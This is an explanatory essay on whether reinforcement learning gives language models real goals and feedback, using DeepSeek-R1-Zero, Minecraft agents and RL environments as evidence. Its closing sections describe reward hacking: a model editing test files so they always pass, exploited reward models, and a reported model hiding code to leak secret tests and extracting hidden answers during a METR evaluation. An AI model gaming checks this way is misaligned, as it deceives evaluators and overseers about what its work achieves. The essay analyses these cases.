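Developers usually start with a base model trained on text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for succeeding at a task. Patel considers what the model learned from text a useful prior. Sutton denies that a system without ground truth can have a prior, but accepts prior knowledge from people once there is a reward to check it against.

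This concession supports most of Patel's argument. Suppose a company finishes pretraining a model on Friday and starts rewarding it for correct answers on Monday, without changing its weights in between. By Sutton's rule, the model has no prior knowledge on Friday, but on Monday there is a right answer, and the model's probabilities are a first guess that rewards can correct. Whether pretraining is a useful starting point then depends on how good that guess is.

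The example of the two balls gives an idea of how much this matters. The ball-dropper's average progress per trial depends on how often it already gives the right answer. With the same step size of 0.1, and if its record of the average reward keeps up with its success, it needs roughly this many trials before it says "together" half the time:

| Starting probability of "together" | Trials needed to reach 50% |
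|---|---|
| 20% | 33 |
| 1% | 540 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 |

The learner got its 20% from imitating writers, and starting there takes about 500 fewer trials than starting at 1%. But a learner that had read nothing could toss a coin between the two answers and start at 50%. For this question, reading gives the learner a worse start because most of the writers were wrong. If 9,999 writers in 10,000 had been wrong, the learner would need about 50,000 trials to unlearn what they taught it. This fairly illustrates Sutton's worry about human knowledge.

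But the coin toss works only because somebody has already narrowed the answers to two. An untrained language model choosing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce "together" about once in 100,000 tries. Training on even the mostly mistaken documents raises that to one in five, because the model learns what kind of answer fits the question.

### The first success

A learner that never succeeds learns nothing from reward. In the ball-dropper's rule, each change is proportional to the reward minus the average reward so far, and if every reward is zero, the difference is zero too. Developers of reasoning models often have the model attempt the same problem many times and compare the attempts. If it has a 1% chance of success at each try and makes 64 tries, the chance of at least one success is

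1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 47%

Suppose exactly one of the 64 attempts succeeds. The average reward is about 0.016, so the successful attempt is 0.984 above the average and each of the others is 0.016 below it. Training makes the successful attempt much more likely and each failure slightly less likely. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, 64 attempts would include a success only 0.006% of the time, and nearly all the computing would be wasted.

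A good starting point matters more in longer tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with two options, and one wrong choice ruins the attempt. Random choices succeed about once in a million tries. A learner that picks the right option only 80% of the time at each step succeeds about once in 87 tries, and has a 52% chance of at least one success in 64. Reinforcement learning can use these occasional successes to improve the learner. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, relied on such successes when it trained its model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining.

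Shunyu Yao's April 2025 essay *The Second Half* makes a general version of this argument. Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, writes that the field has found a single recipe for tasks as different as software engineering, competition mathematics and operating a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Its ingredients include massive language pretraining, scale, and the idea of combining reasoning with action. He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, and says that researchers concentrated for a long time on the algorithm. On this view, pretraining supplies the priors, which they had neglected.

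Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, tried to train an agent without pretraining on human text. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel about his work on OpenAI's Universe project, where he wanted an agent to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that clicks and types at random rarely earns a reward, so it could use enormous amounts of computing without starting to learn. Developers now build such agents on top of language models. Karpathy's account is a recollection, not a controlled comparison, and much besides pretraining has improved since then.

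Pretraining is also a much denser source of information than reward. A document supplies the correct token at every position, whereas an attempt at a problem may produce only a single number at the end, and Patel notes that the attempt can be tens of thousands of tokens long. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, learning whether it passed or failed provides about 0.08 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. Sutton could answer that this comparison includes only the reward, and that an agent with a transition model would also learn from everything it observed during the attempt.

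Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, an image he takes from a talk by Sutskever. Nobody could have gone directly from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants, so fossil fuels were a necessary stage even though they will run out. He thinks somebody will probably find a method that learns everything from scratch and outperforms all earlier systems, but he doesn't expect it to come first. The comparison also supports Sutton in one respect. Countries that built their roads and power stations around fossil fuels have found them hard to give up, and Sutton similarly complains that researchers find it hard to stop relying on human knowledge.

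According to Patel, nobody could have trained a model from scratch with reinforcement learning alone to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad or write whole applications. The arithmetic makes this plausible, but he cites no experiment. The best comparisons of starting with and without human examples come from games.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 its developers introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, used no human games, and became the stronger player. They later extended the method to chess and shogi as AlphaZero.

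The result shows that human examples are not always necessary, but not that they do lasting harm, because AlphaGo had also become better than any person. Patel concludes that human data need not hold a system back, and that with enough training it just stops helping much. AlphaGo Zero also had a different network and a simpler way of searching through moves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human examples.

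A program that learns Go by playing against itself also has no trouble getting its first success. Its opponent is always equally skilled and every game has a winner, so half of the results are successes from the start, even if every move is random. A beginner at mathematics has no such guarantee and can fail to prove a theorem in a million attempts.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he felt vindicated by the success of learning without human games. He added that it "could have gone either way", because prior knowledge can help. If the outcome was open, it only weakly supports a general rule against starting with human knowledge.

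### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is closer to the situation Karpathy described. In this video game, the player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world made of blocks. To make a diamond pickaxe, the player has to cut wood, make a crafting table and wooden tools, dig up stone, smelt iron in a furnace, and find diamonds deep underground. This usually takes a proficient person more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

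*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI program that plays Minecraft with the same controls as a person and acts 20 times a second. To get its first log, the program has to attack a tree for 60 actions in a row. A player that attacks at random half the time has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of doing so in any 60 actions, or about one in a billion billion. Standing in front of the tree, it would wait about 3.7 billion years on average for the log.

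The researchers therefore began with imitation. They collected 70,000 hours of suitable video of people playing, but the videos didn't record which keys the players had pressed. So they paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded the keys, and trained one network on these recordings to work out each action from the pictures before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later pictures show the action's result. The network identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy, and the researchers used it to label the 70,000 hours of video.

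They then trained a second network to predict each action from what the player had seen so far. This is next-token prediction with key presses and mouse movements in place of words. The resulting program could chop down trees, swim and hunt animals, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

Finally, Baker and colleagues trained programs by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and ten minutes for each game. They compared several starting points:

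| Start of reinforcement learning | What the program learned to get |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost nothing; it never collected logs reliably |
| Imitation of the 70,000 hours | Everything up to iron ore and a furnace |
| The same, plus more imitation of early play | Diamonds in almost 20% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Paid players who had been asked to make the pickaxe found diamonds in 15% of ten-minute games and made the pickaxe in 12%.

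The second program's failure illustrates the problem of the first success. It had furnaces and iron ore but never learned to smelt the iron, probably because after imitation it was still too unlikely to use a furnace correctly. It needed more imitation before it could improve further by trial and error.

The experiment also showed that a learner can lose a useful prior before using it. Throughout reinforcement learning, the researchers penalised the program for moving too far from the imitator's choices. Without this penalty, the program got no further than making crafting tables, even with the best starting point. While learning to chop wood, it apparently lost skills it had copied from people but didn't need yet.

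*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025) describes DreamerV3, a program that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. DreamerV3 is close to the kind of agent that Sutton wants. Its three networks learn a transition model, a value function and a policy. The policy is trained on sequences of up to 16 steps predicted by the transition model, and the value function estimates the reward that would come after those steps.

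All the agents that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps. Other reinforcement learning programs got as far as an iron pickaxe but never found one. The result is impressive, but the two projects set their programs different tasks:

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play | 70,000 hours of video | None |
| The program's own play | About 190,000 hours | About 1,400 hours |
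| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | A research competition's set of actions, with easier block breaking |
| Target | Diamond pickaxe | Diamond |
| Computing | 720 processors for nine days, for the imitation alone | One processor for nine days |

The easier block breaking matters most. Hafner and colleagues used it because a program that picks actions partly at random has difficulty holding a key down, the same difficulty that produced the figure of 3.7 billion years. DreamerV3 therefore shows that people can help a learner to its first success by simplifying the controls instead of providing examples, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding that a beginner with a mouse and keyboard makes no progress. People can also give rewards for progress along the way, as Baker and colleagues did. Both methods still rely on human knowledge, although they are much easier to provide than 70,000 hours of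 video.

DreamerV3 also supports the reply that learning from reward is only part of learning from experience. On a set of 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked different kinds of feedback from shaping what the program learned about its surroundings. Its performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on predicting reward. An agent that hasn't yet succeeded can therefore still learn how its world works, even though it doesn't know what to aim for.

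Go and Minecraft are closed worlds. Their rules don't change, a program can measure success exactly, and a player who loses or dies can start again. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) calls Go "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe" and finds it hard to see how the same approach would work in the messiness of reality.

The next version of Dreamer, Dreamer 4, returned to human examples partly for this reason. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learns from 2,500 hours of recorded human play without interacting with the game during training. According to the paper, a half-trained robot often can't practise in the physical world, because somebody would have to keep it safe, put everything back after each attempt and provide rewards. Human recordings can help a learner avoid dangerous failures as well as reach its first success.

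### The bitter lesson

Sutton's distrust of human knowledge comes from the history of his field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that use more and more computing power, such as search and learning, had beaten methods that rely on what people know. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which always helps at first. Then progress slows, and the breakthrough eventually comes from people who relied on computing power instead.

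His examples come from four fields. In chess, Deep Blue won by searching through a huge number of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did far more computing. Computer vision researchers used to have programs look for edges and simple shapes, but now use networks that learn what to look for.

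Sutton wrote that human knowledge and computing power "need not run counter to each other", but that they usually do. He argued that researchers have limited time and become committed to whichever approach they choose, and that built-in knowledge makes a program harder to scale up. When Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience, Sutton agreed that nothing in principle prevents this, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He thought this was because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach, but admitted that he was speculating.

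Starting with human knowledge doesn't always keep developers from moving beyond it. AlphaGo's developers started with human games and beat the best players. In 2017, a year after their paper on AlphaGo, they published a program that learned without human games. Sutton's list also includes only famous cases where general methods beat built-in knowledge. It leaves out programs in which built-in knowledge helped and nobody found anything better, so we can't tell from it how often human knowledge hinders progress.

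The lesson is also hard to apply to language models because they learn their knowledge from data, while in most of the 2019 cases people wrote their knowledge into the program by hand. Sutton counted learning from data as a victory for general methods in speech recognition, where he praised deep learning "on huge training sets". People had to transcribe many of the recordings in those sets. If learning from human transcripts counted as a general method in 2019, learning from human documents should at least partly count as one too.

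Sutton partly agrees. He told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that language models are both a good and a bad example for his essay. Training on the internet made it possible to use vastly more computing power, but the internet is finite, and he expects reliance on it to eventually hold the models back.

The warning about lock-in still has some force. Karpathy, who builds language models, grants that people are involved at every stage. They wrote the pretraining text, they select the examples for later training, and engineers adjust the mixture of tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody has an algorithm that could run on its own and learn everything from experience. A company that has spent years on language models has many reasons to keep improving them instead of starting again. That is a risk for the field, but it doesn't make language models a bad starting point. Whether human text also limits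 what a model can eventually achieve is a separate question.

By 2026 Sutton had largely given up his claim that a base model has no prior. He had said that prior knowledge and learning should be friends, and Javed had accepted any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that he expects developers to copy an experienced robot and let the copy keep learning, instead of training each new robot from the internet at great expense. The copy would have an enormous prior, but one that the first robot had tested by acting on it.

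### What evolution provides

Sutton often cites animals as proof that a mind can learn from experience without a stage like pretraining. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it moved its muscles at random, as an untrained policy would. He thinks that its DNA encodes a powerful starting point, and that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because developers can't rerun evolution, but they can use a vast supply of documents to give reinforcement learning a starting point.

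When they spoke, Patel objected that evolution and pretraining provide different things. He put human DNA at three gigabytes, far too little to describe every connection in a brain. The real figure is 750 megabytes, because each of the three billion letters needs only two bits. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so that is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each. Evolution must therefore mostly supply a way to grow a brain and learn with it, while pretraining puts knowledge directly into the weights.

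Karpathy told Patel he was right to push back, and distinguished two effects of pretraining. The model picks up knowledge, and it also develops general abilities, such as in-context learning, from the patterns in the text. Only these abilities resemble what evolution gives an animal. Karpathy suspects the knowledge may even hold models back because they rely on it too much, and he would like to find ways to remove some of it. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues support this distinction, since a network that had only copied an expert learned how to investigate connections the expert had never encountered.

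A second difference between evolution and pretraining favours Sutton. Evolution tested whether the zebra's inborn abilities worked in the world, because lions ate the zebras that couldn't run. Pretraining has no such test. A base model that predicts the heavier ball will land first does well as long as the people who wrote its training text said so too. But some human knowledge went through a similar test before anyone wrote it down, since people who followed bad advice about which mushrooms to eat were less likely to survive and pass it on.

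Karpathy gives his own view a double-digit percentage chance of being wrong, and he still thinks developers should borrow more from animals, such as curiosity and play. But his argument weakens the appeal to squirrels, because a squirrel that learns a great deal from experience is building on millions of years of evolution, not learning everything from scratch.

### Do children learn by imitation?

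Sutton also disagreed with Patel's claim that children learn from imitation at first. He replied that he sees babies in their first six months waving their hands and moving their eyes with nobody showing them how. He said that psychologists recognise basic processes for prediction and for trial and error, but "no basic animal learning process called imitation".

Psychologists have argued for decades about how early people can imitate. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies a few weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. If that is right, people can imitate almost from birth.

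However, simpler explanations are hard to rule out. Suppose a baby sticks out its tongue in 30% of trials after an adult does so, and in 10% when the adult keeps a still face. This looks like copying, but if the baby also does it in 30% of trials after the adult opens their mouth, it may stick out its tongue whenever something interests it. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues made comparisons like these, testing the same babies repeatedly with a range of gestures, and found no good evidence of imitation. Meltzoff and other researchers criticised their methods and argued that the data did show babies copying the tongue movement.

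Sutton was therefore too confident in calling the point obvious. He may be right about newborns, but his conclusion about learning in general doesn't follow, because an ability that develops later can still save a great deal of trial and error. Children can't talk in their first six months either, and nobody would leave language out of an account of how people learn.

Henrich's example of seal hunters, as Patel retells it, shows how much people gain by starting from what others already know. A hunter has to make bait, find the seal, kill it, and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. If the whole process has ten stages, with four reasonable ways to do each, there are about a million combinations, and a hunter who tried a new one every day would need almost 3,000 years to try them all. The figure is too high if the hunter can see which stage went wrong, but a family that eats badly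 prepared meat may die before it can try again. By copying their elders, young hunters start with a method that already works, which they then test by hunting.

This is close to what Patel proposes for language models, though hunters and models copy differently. Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn the way models do in pretraining, where the training sets the correct output at every step. An animal can watch another one, but nobody moves its muscles for it. The closest case he can think of is an adult holding a child's hand to guide a spoon. He compares human learning from examples to giving a model a maths problem and a worked solution, then rewarding it if it solves the problem, which would be reinforcement learning.

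In 2025 Sutton called what people learn from each other a small addition to trial and error. By 2026 he had told Sequoia Capital that it is "extremely important", though he still denied that it is supervised learning. Javed said in the same conversation that their agents should learn about human culture as part of their experience. Such an agent could read the same books as a language model, but it could also try out what it read.

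## Does reinforcement learning on reasoning models supply the missing goals and feedback?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already lets language models try out some of what they have read. Patel relied on this kind of training when he brought up the Mathematical Olympiad. This training appears to supply both things Sutton found missing from next-token prediction, since the reward can serve as a goal and the check as ground truth.

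### One update, step by step

A common method is group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Suppose a model has to solve a problem from a mathematics competition.

1. The model writes eight answers. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program compares the final number in each answer with the correct one, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two of the eight match.
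3. The program works out the average reward, 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Here it is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
4. It then gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The two correct answers get (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and the six wrong ones get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.
5. It adjusts the weights to make every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

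The method also limits how much one update can change the probabilities, and it usually penalizes moving too far from an earlier version of the model. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact advantages depend on how the program computes the standard deviation. Another common formula gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

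| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to discourage |

A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time will fail all eight attempts about one time in ten. A much weaker model will nearly always fail all eight, so this training needs to start with a model that is already fairly capable.

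Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right number, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. This mostly averages out over many attempts, because mistakes are more common in wrong answers. The kind of agent Sutton describes would use a value function, whose estimate would fall at the mistake and rise at the correction. DeepSeek deliberately left out the value function because it would need a network about as large as the model, and that network would have to predict from a partial answer whether the whole would be right, even though the model might still change its approach. The training has a policy and a reward, but no value function or separate transition model.

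### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* describes such training in detail. DeepSeek published it in January 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* that September. To make R1-Zero, the company took a base model with 671 billion weights and applied reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions. In each of 10,400 rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The prompt told it to reason first and then answer. It received one reward for a correct answer and another of equal weight for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. It received no reward for reasoning in any particular way.

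DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American competition for high school students. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The trained model scored 86.7% when it wrote many answers to each problem and submitted the most common one. On the hardest level of another set of mathematics problems, its score rose from about 55% to 90%.

R1-Zero also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake", "check" and "wait", and found that the model used them five to seven times as often by the end of training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between rounds 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after round 8,000. In one solution, the model stopped partway through an equation, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment",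 and went back to the beginning.

The model may not have discovered longer answers entirely on its own. At round 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the answer length jumped. The word "wait" became common at about the same time. The training method can also favour long answers. The version in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is discouraged only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000. The formula in DeepSeek's paper doesn't show this division, so it is unclear how much it affected R1-Zero.

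The higher scores are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data may have included some reworded AIME problems. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on problems from a 2024 Chinese competition held after that data had been collected.

Only the reinforcement learning was done "without worked solutions". The base model had already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including step-by-step reasoning, and some of the web pages in its training data contained answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this training let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones.

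DeepSeek then tried imitation too. It selected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, and human annotators and another model rewrote them in a more natural style. A base model trained on these examples scored 59.0% on the AIME problems. Imitation was therefore a quick way to gain most of the improvement, but it depended on solutions that reinforcement learning had produced. The finished model, R1, combined both kinds of training and reached 79.8%. It did worse than R1-Zero on the Chinese competition, where it scored 78.8%, and on a set of graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5% and R1-Zero 75.8%. DeepSeek suspects that human solutions can hold a model back because they often leave out checking and changes of mind. This somewhat supports Sutton's distrust of human examples, although R1 went through so much other training that we can't tell from the scores what caused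 the difference.

For mathematics, then, two of Sutton's claims no longer hold. R1-Zero had a goal in Sutton's sense, a reward to maximise, and its answers were right or wrong regardless of what any writer would have said. His chapter with Silver lists DeepSeek's work among the signs that the move to experience may have begun, because the model generated its own data.

### From competition problems to office software

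In January 2025 this training was still narrow. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because testing a repair to a large program takes a long time. The effect shows in a comparison of R1 with V3, an ordinary chat model that DeepSeek built from the same base model.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Rating on Codeforces, a programming competition site | 1134 | 2029 |
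| Repairing faults in real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |

The first two kinds of problem are quick to check, and R1 improved enormously on them. It improved far less on repairs.

Developers soon extended the method to models that use tools. *DeepDiver* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for a model that searches the open web, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) for one that uses tools while solving mathematics problems. To train a model for longer jobs, a company needs an environment, meaning real or simulated software in which the model can act, together with tasks and a way to score them. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reported that the supplier Mercor was building simulated software for agents to practise reviewing patient records and legal contracts.

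Barber and Denain, in *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI. Mathematics and coding came first, but the suppliers now see strong growth in office work, such as finding customer records in Salesforce, filing reports and editing spreadsheets. Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments in a year. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major recent gains in capability to a rapid increase in the computing power that companies spend on reinforcement learning. (This is Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, and not Sutton's interviewer.)

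Most of this comes from interviews and the trade press, because the leading companies publish little about their training. These sources are good evidence of how money is being spent, but weaker evidence of how much each environment improves a model.

### Is mathematics a special case?

Sutton's concession to Patel covered only mathematics, where the rules are known. "The empirical world has to be learned", he said.

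R1-Zero's training shows what he meant. The model received a problem, wrote thousands of tokens and got a reward at the end. Nothing from outside reached it while it was writing. When it wrote "wait", it was reacting to its own text. A model can work this way in mathematics because the problem contains everything that determines the answer. But however long it thinks, it can't work out whether a patient is allergic to penicillin if nobody has tested for it.

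Software agents are a harder case for Sutton. Silver and Sutton themselves note that coding ability increasingly depends on running programs and observing what happens. A programming language has known rules, as mathematics does, but an agent repairing a program doesn't know what is in a file until it opens it, or what another company's server will send back until it sends a request. A good agent therefore has to form expectations, act, and change its plan when the result isn't what it expected. Reinforcement learning rewards this behavior because agents that ignore error messages fail more often.

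However, the training makes poor use of what the agent sees. Suppose an attempt at a repair takes 30 commands, and the computer returns 20,000 tokens of file contents and error messages. The agent can read all of this during the attempt, but the update changes only the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote, based on a single number. Developers generally leave the computer's replies out of the calculation, so the model, unlike a transition model, is not directly trained to predict them.

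Patel accepts this criticism. The obvious remedy is to train the model to predict everything it observes, but he has heard from researchers that the simplest way to do this doesn't work well. Zhang and colleagues found that models improved when trained to predict the results of their own actions, which suggests that more careful versions can work. For software, then, what is missing is better use of the feedback the model already receives.

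Feedback is hard to get outside a computer. DeepSeek's paper suggests that future models might check their results with chemical or biological reagents. R1-Zero's training cost about $202,000 in rented computing, or less than four cents per answer. If each of the 5.3 million answers had needed $10 of materials, the materials would have cost $53 million. If each round had taken a day in the laboratory, with the round's 512 experiments running side by side, the training would have lasted 28 years. An AI company would have to train the model on far fewer attempts, or do most of the training in a simulator and use laboratory results to correct the simulator.

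Comparing a group of answers also requires several attempts from the same starting point. A program can repeatedly restore a folder of code to its original state, but a doctor can't return a patient to their original condition to try another treatment, and a shop can't rerun last Monday with different prices. If the model tries one treatment on each of eight patients, some of the difference in reward will reflect how ill each patient was.

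A value function would help here. It estimates how well this particular patient is likely to do, so the program can compare the result with that estimate instead of with seven other attempts. The fuller agent that Sutton prefers has this advantage, but language models can have it too. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a value network alongside the model. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on mathematics problems, the older one did considerably worse at its usual settings but almost as well after careful tuning.

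So Sutton is right that success in mathematics doesn't prove that the same training will work in a hospital or a market. But known rules explain only part of the difference. Mathematics is also easier because a check takes almost no time or money, gives the same result every time and can be repeated from the same starting point. Much software work has these advantages too, even when the agent has to find out what its actions do. A clinical trial has none of them, which would be just as much of a problem for an agent that had never been trained on human text.

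### Who builds the environments?

Patel's version of Sutton's case also covers this training, because people build the environments. Patel called them "human furnished playgrounds".

People choosing the goal can't be the whole problem, because Sutton accepts any reward function. He counts AlphaZero as a success for learning from experience, even though people invented chess and decided that AlphaZero should try to win. What people supply besides the goal matters more, and it varies greatly from task to task.

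| Task | What people supply | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules | The result of the game |
| Competition mathematics | The problem and its answer | A comparison with that answer |
| Repairing a program | A bug report, the faulty code and tests | Running the tests |
| Multiple-choice chemistry | The question and the correct option | A comparison with that option |
| A helpful reply | Instructions and examples for a judge | The judge's preference |

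The program that marks the mathematics and chemistry questions compares each answer with a key. A careful solver can prove from the problem itself that a mathematics key is wrong, but showing that a chemistry key is wrong takes an experiment, which the model cannot run. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of them in chemistry. If one of these had asked which of two balls lands first, and the key had been "the heavier", reinforcement learning would have taught the model to answer "the heavier". The model learns by trial and error, but it learns what the examiner believes. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent rewarded for matching expert answers can inherit the experts' mistakes, just like one that imitates their thoughts.

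A model can also exhaust a set of problems. Once it solves a problem in all eight attempts, it learns nothing more from that problem. A fixed set of tasks does not get harder as the model improves, whereas in Go the opponent improves along with the learner. Silver and Sutton similarly expect a strong agent to quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data. Someone then has to build harder tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from Mercor describes a shift from low-skilled crowd workers to engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers, who work in teams on new environments. Mercor makes money from this work and has reason to stress the need for it, but the need is plausible. The supply of such experts does not double every few years, as computing power has tended to.

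How serious this is depends on whether skills carry over to tasks the model was not trained on. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which could enlarge parts of a photograph, reason about them and work out where it was taken. According to the paper, OpenAI had not trained o3 specifically for this. But R1-Zero, which was trained on mathematics, code, science and logic, scored only 24.7% on a test of open-ended requests, where another model compares its replies with those of a rival. R1, whose additional training included writing and conversation, scored 87.6%. R1-Zero's habit of mixing English and Chinese probably lowered its score, but its skill at mathematics clearly did not make it a good writer.

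Sutton told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well. When one does, he thinks it is because people tried different arrangements until one worked. Patel replied that coding agents are getting better at designing programs, even though many different programs can meet the same specification. Sutton didn't think this answered his point, because engineers might have produced the improvement by the same trial and error. He may be right about the cause, but a user with a new task cares whether the skill carries over, and o3's photographs suggest it sometimes does.

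### When another model gives the marks

A program can't check whether a letter of condolence is well written, so developers often have a language model grade it. DeepSeek's paper shows how much people still contribute to this process.

To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of replies. It averaged four judgements of each pair, kept the 66,000 pairs in which the two replies' average scores clearly differed, and trained a reward model on them. In about a page of instructions, people at DeepSeek told V3 that a good reply is helpful, relevant and concise, and that asking for clarification is better than guessing at an ambiguous request. For safety, the company trained a second reward model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe according to its own guidelines.

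The instructions also tell the judge to answer the request itself before it looks at the two replies, and to correct their mistakes by comparison. This is sensible if the judge's own answer is right. If its answer is that the heavier ball lands first, it will treat "together" as a mistake and prefer the other reply, and no one drops the balls to check. V3 was trained on human text and later on human preferences, so its judgement is a copy of what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement.

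DeepSeek also used V3 as a judge when selecting solutions for R1 to imitate. Here V3 received the correct answer along with the solution and only had to decide whether the two agreed. This is much safer, because the judge doesn't need to know the subject well. A lot therefore depends on whether a grading model has something to check against, such as a reference answer, a test result or a measurement, so that its grade reflects outside evidence. Otherwise the grader has only its instructions and general knowledge, and the model being trained learns what a well-read reader would approve of.

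Reward models are also easy to exploit. When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The company therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds of R1's final training. It had avoided reward models for R1-Zero because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

### The score and the task

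Automatic checks have loopholes too. Suppose the eight answers are now attempts to repair a program, and the reward is 1 if all the tests pass. The fault is so difficult that six honest attempts fail. In the other two, the model finds the file with the tests and changes it so that they always pass. The average reward is 0.25, the honest attempts get −0.58, and the two that tampered with the tests get +1.73. These are the same numbers as before, so the update reinforces tampering as strongly as it would a real repair. As tasks get harder, tricks will make up a larger share of the successes. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named it as one of their main concerns.

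In June 2026, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spoiled an attempt by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, to measure the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take a person between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

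| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest figure, almost seven working weeks, is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating didn't resolve the uncertainty, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

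Sol's behaviour counts against the claim that language models have no goals. Its weights didn't change during the test and METR gave it no rewards, yet it made some effort to get a passing result by any available route. By Sutton's thermostat test, this behaviour is most usefully understood as trying to pass. METR did not investigate what in Sol's training had caused it, and says that the wording of a task and the prompts around it can also affect how often a model cheats. But reinforcement learning on automatic checks is an obvious possible cause, because it would reward a passing result however the model got it.

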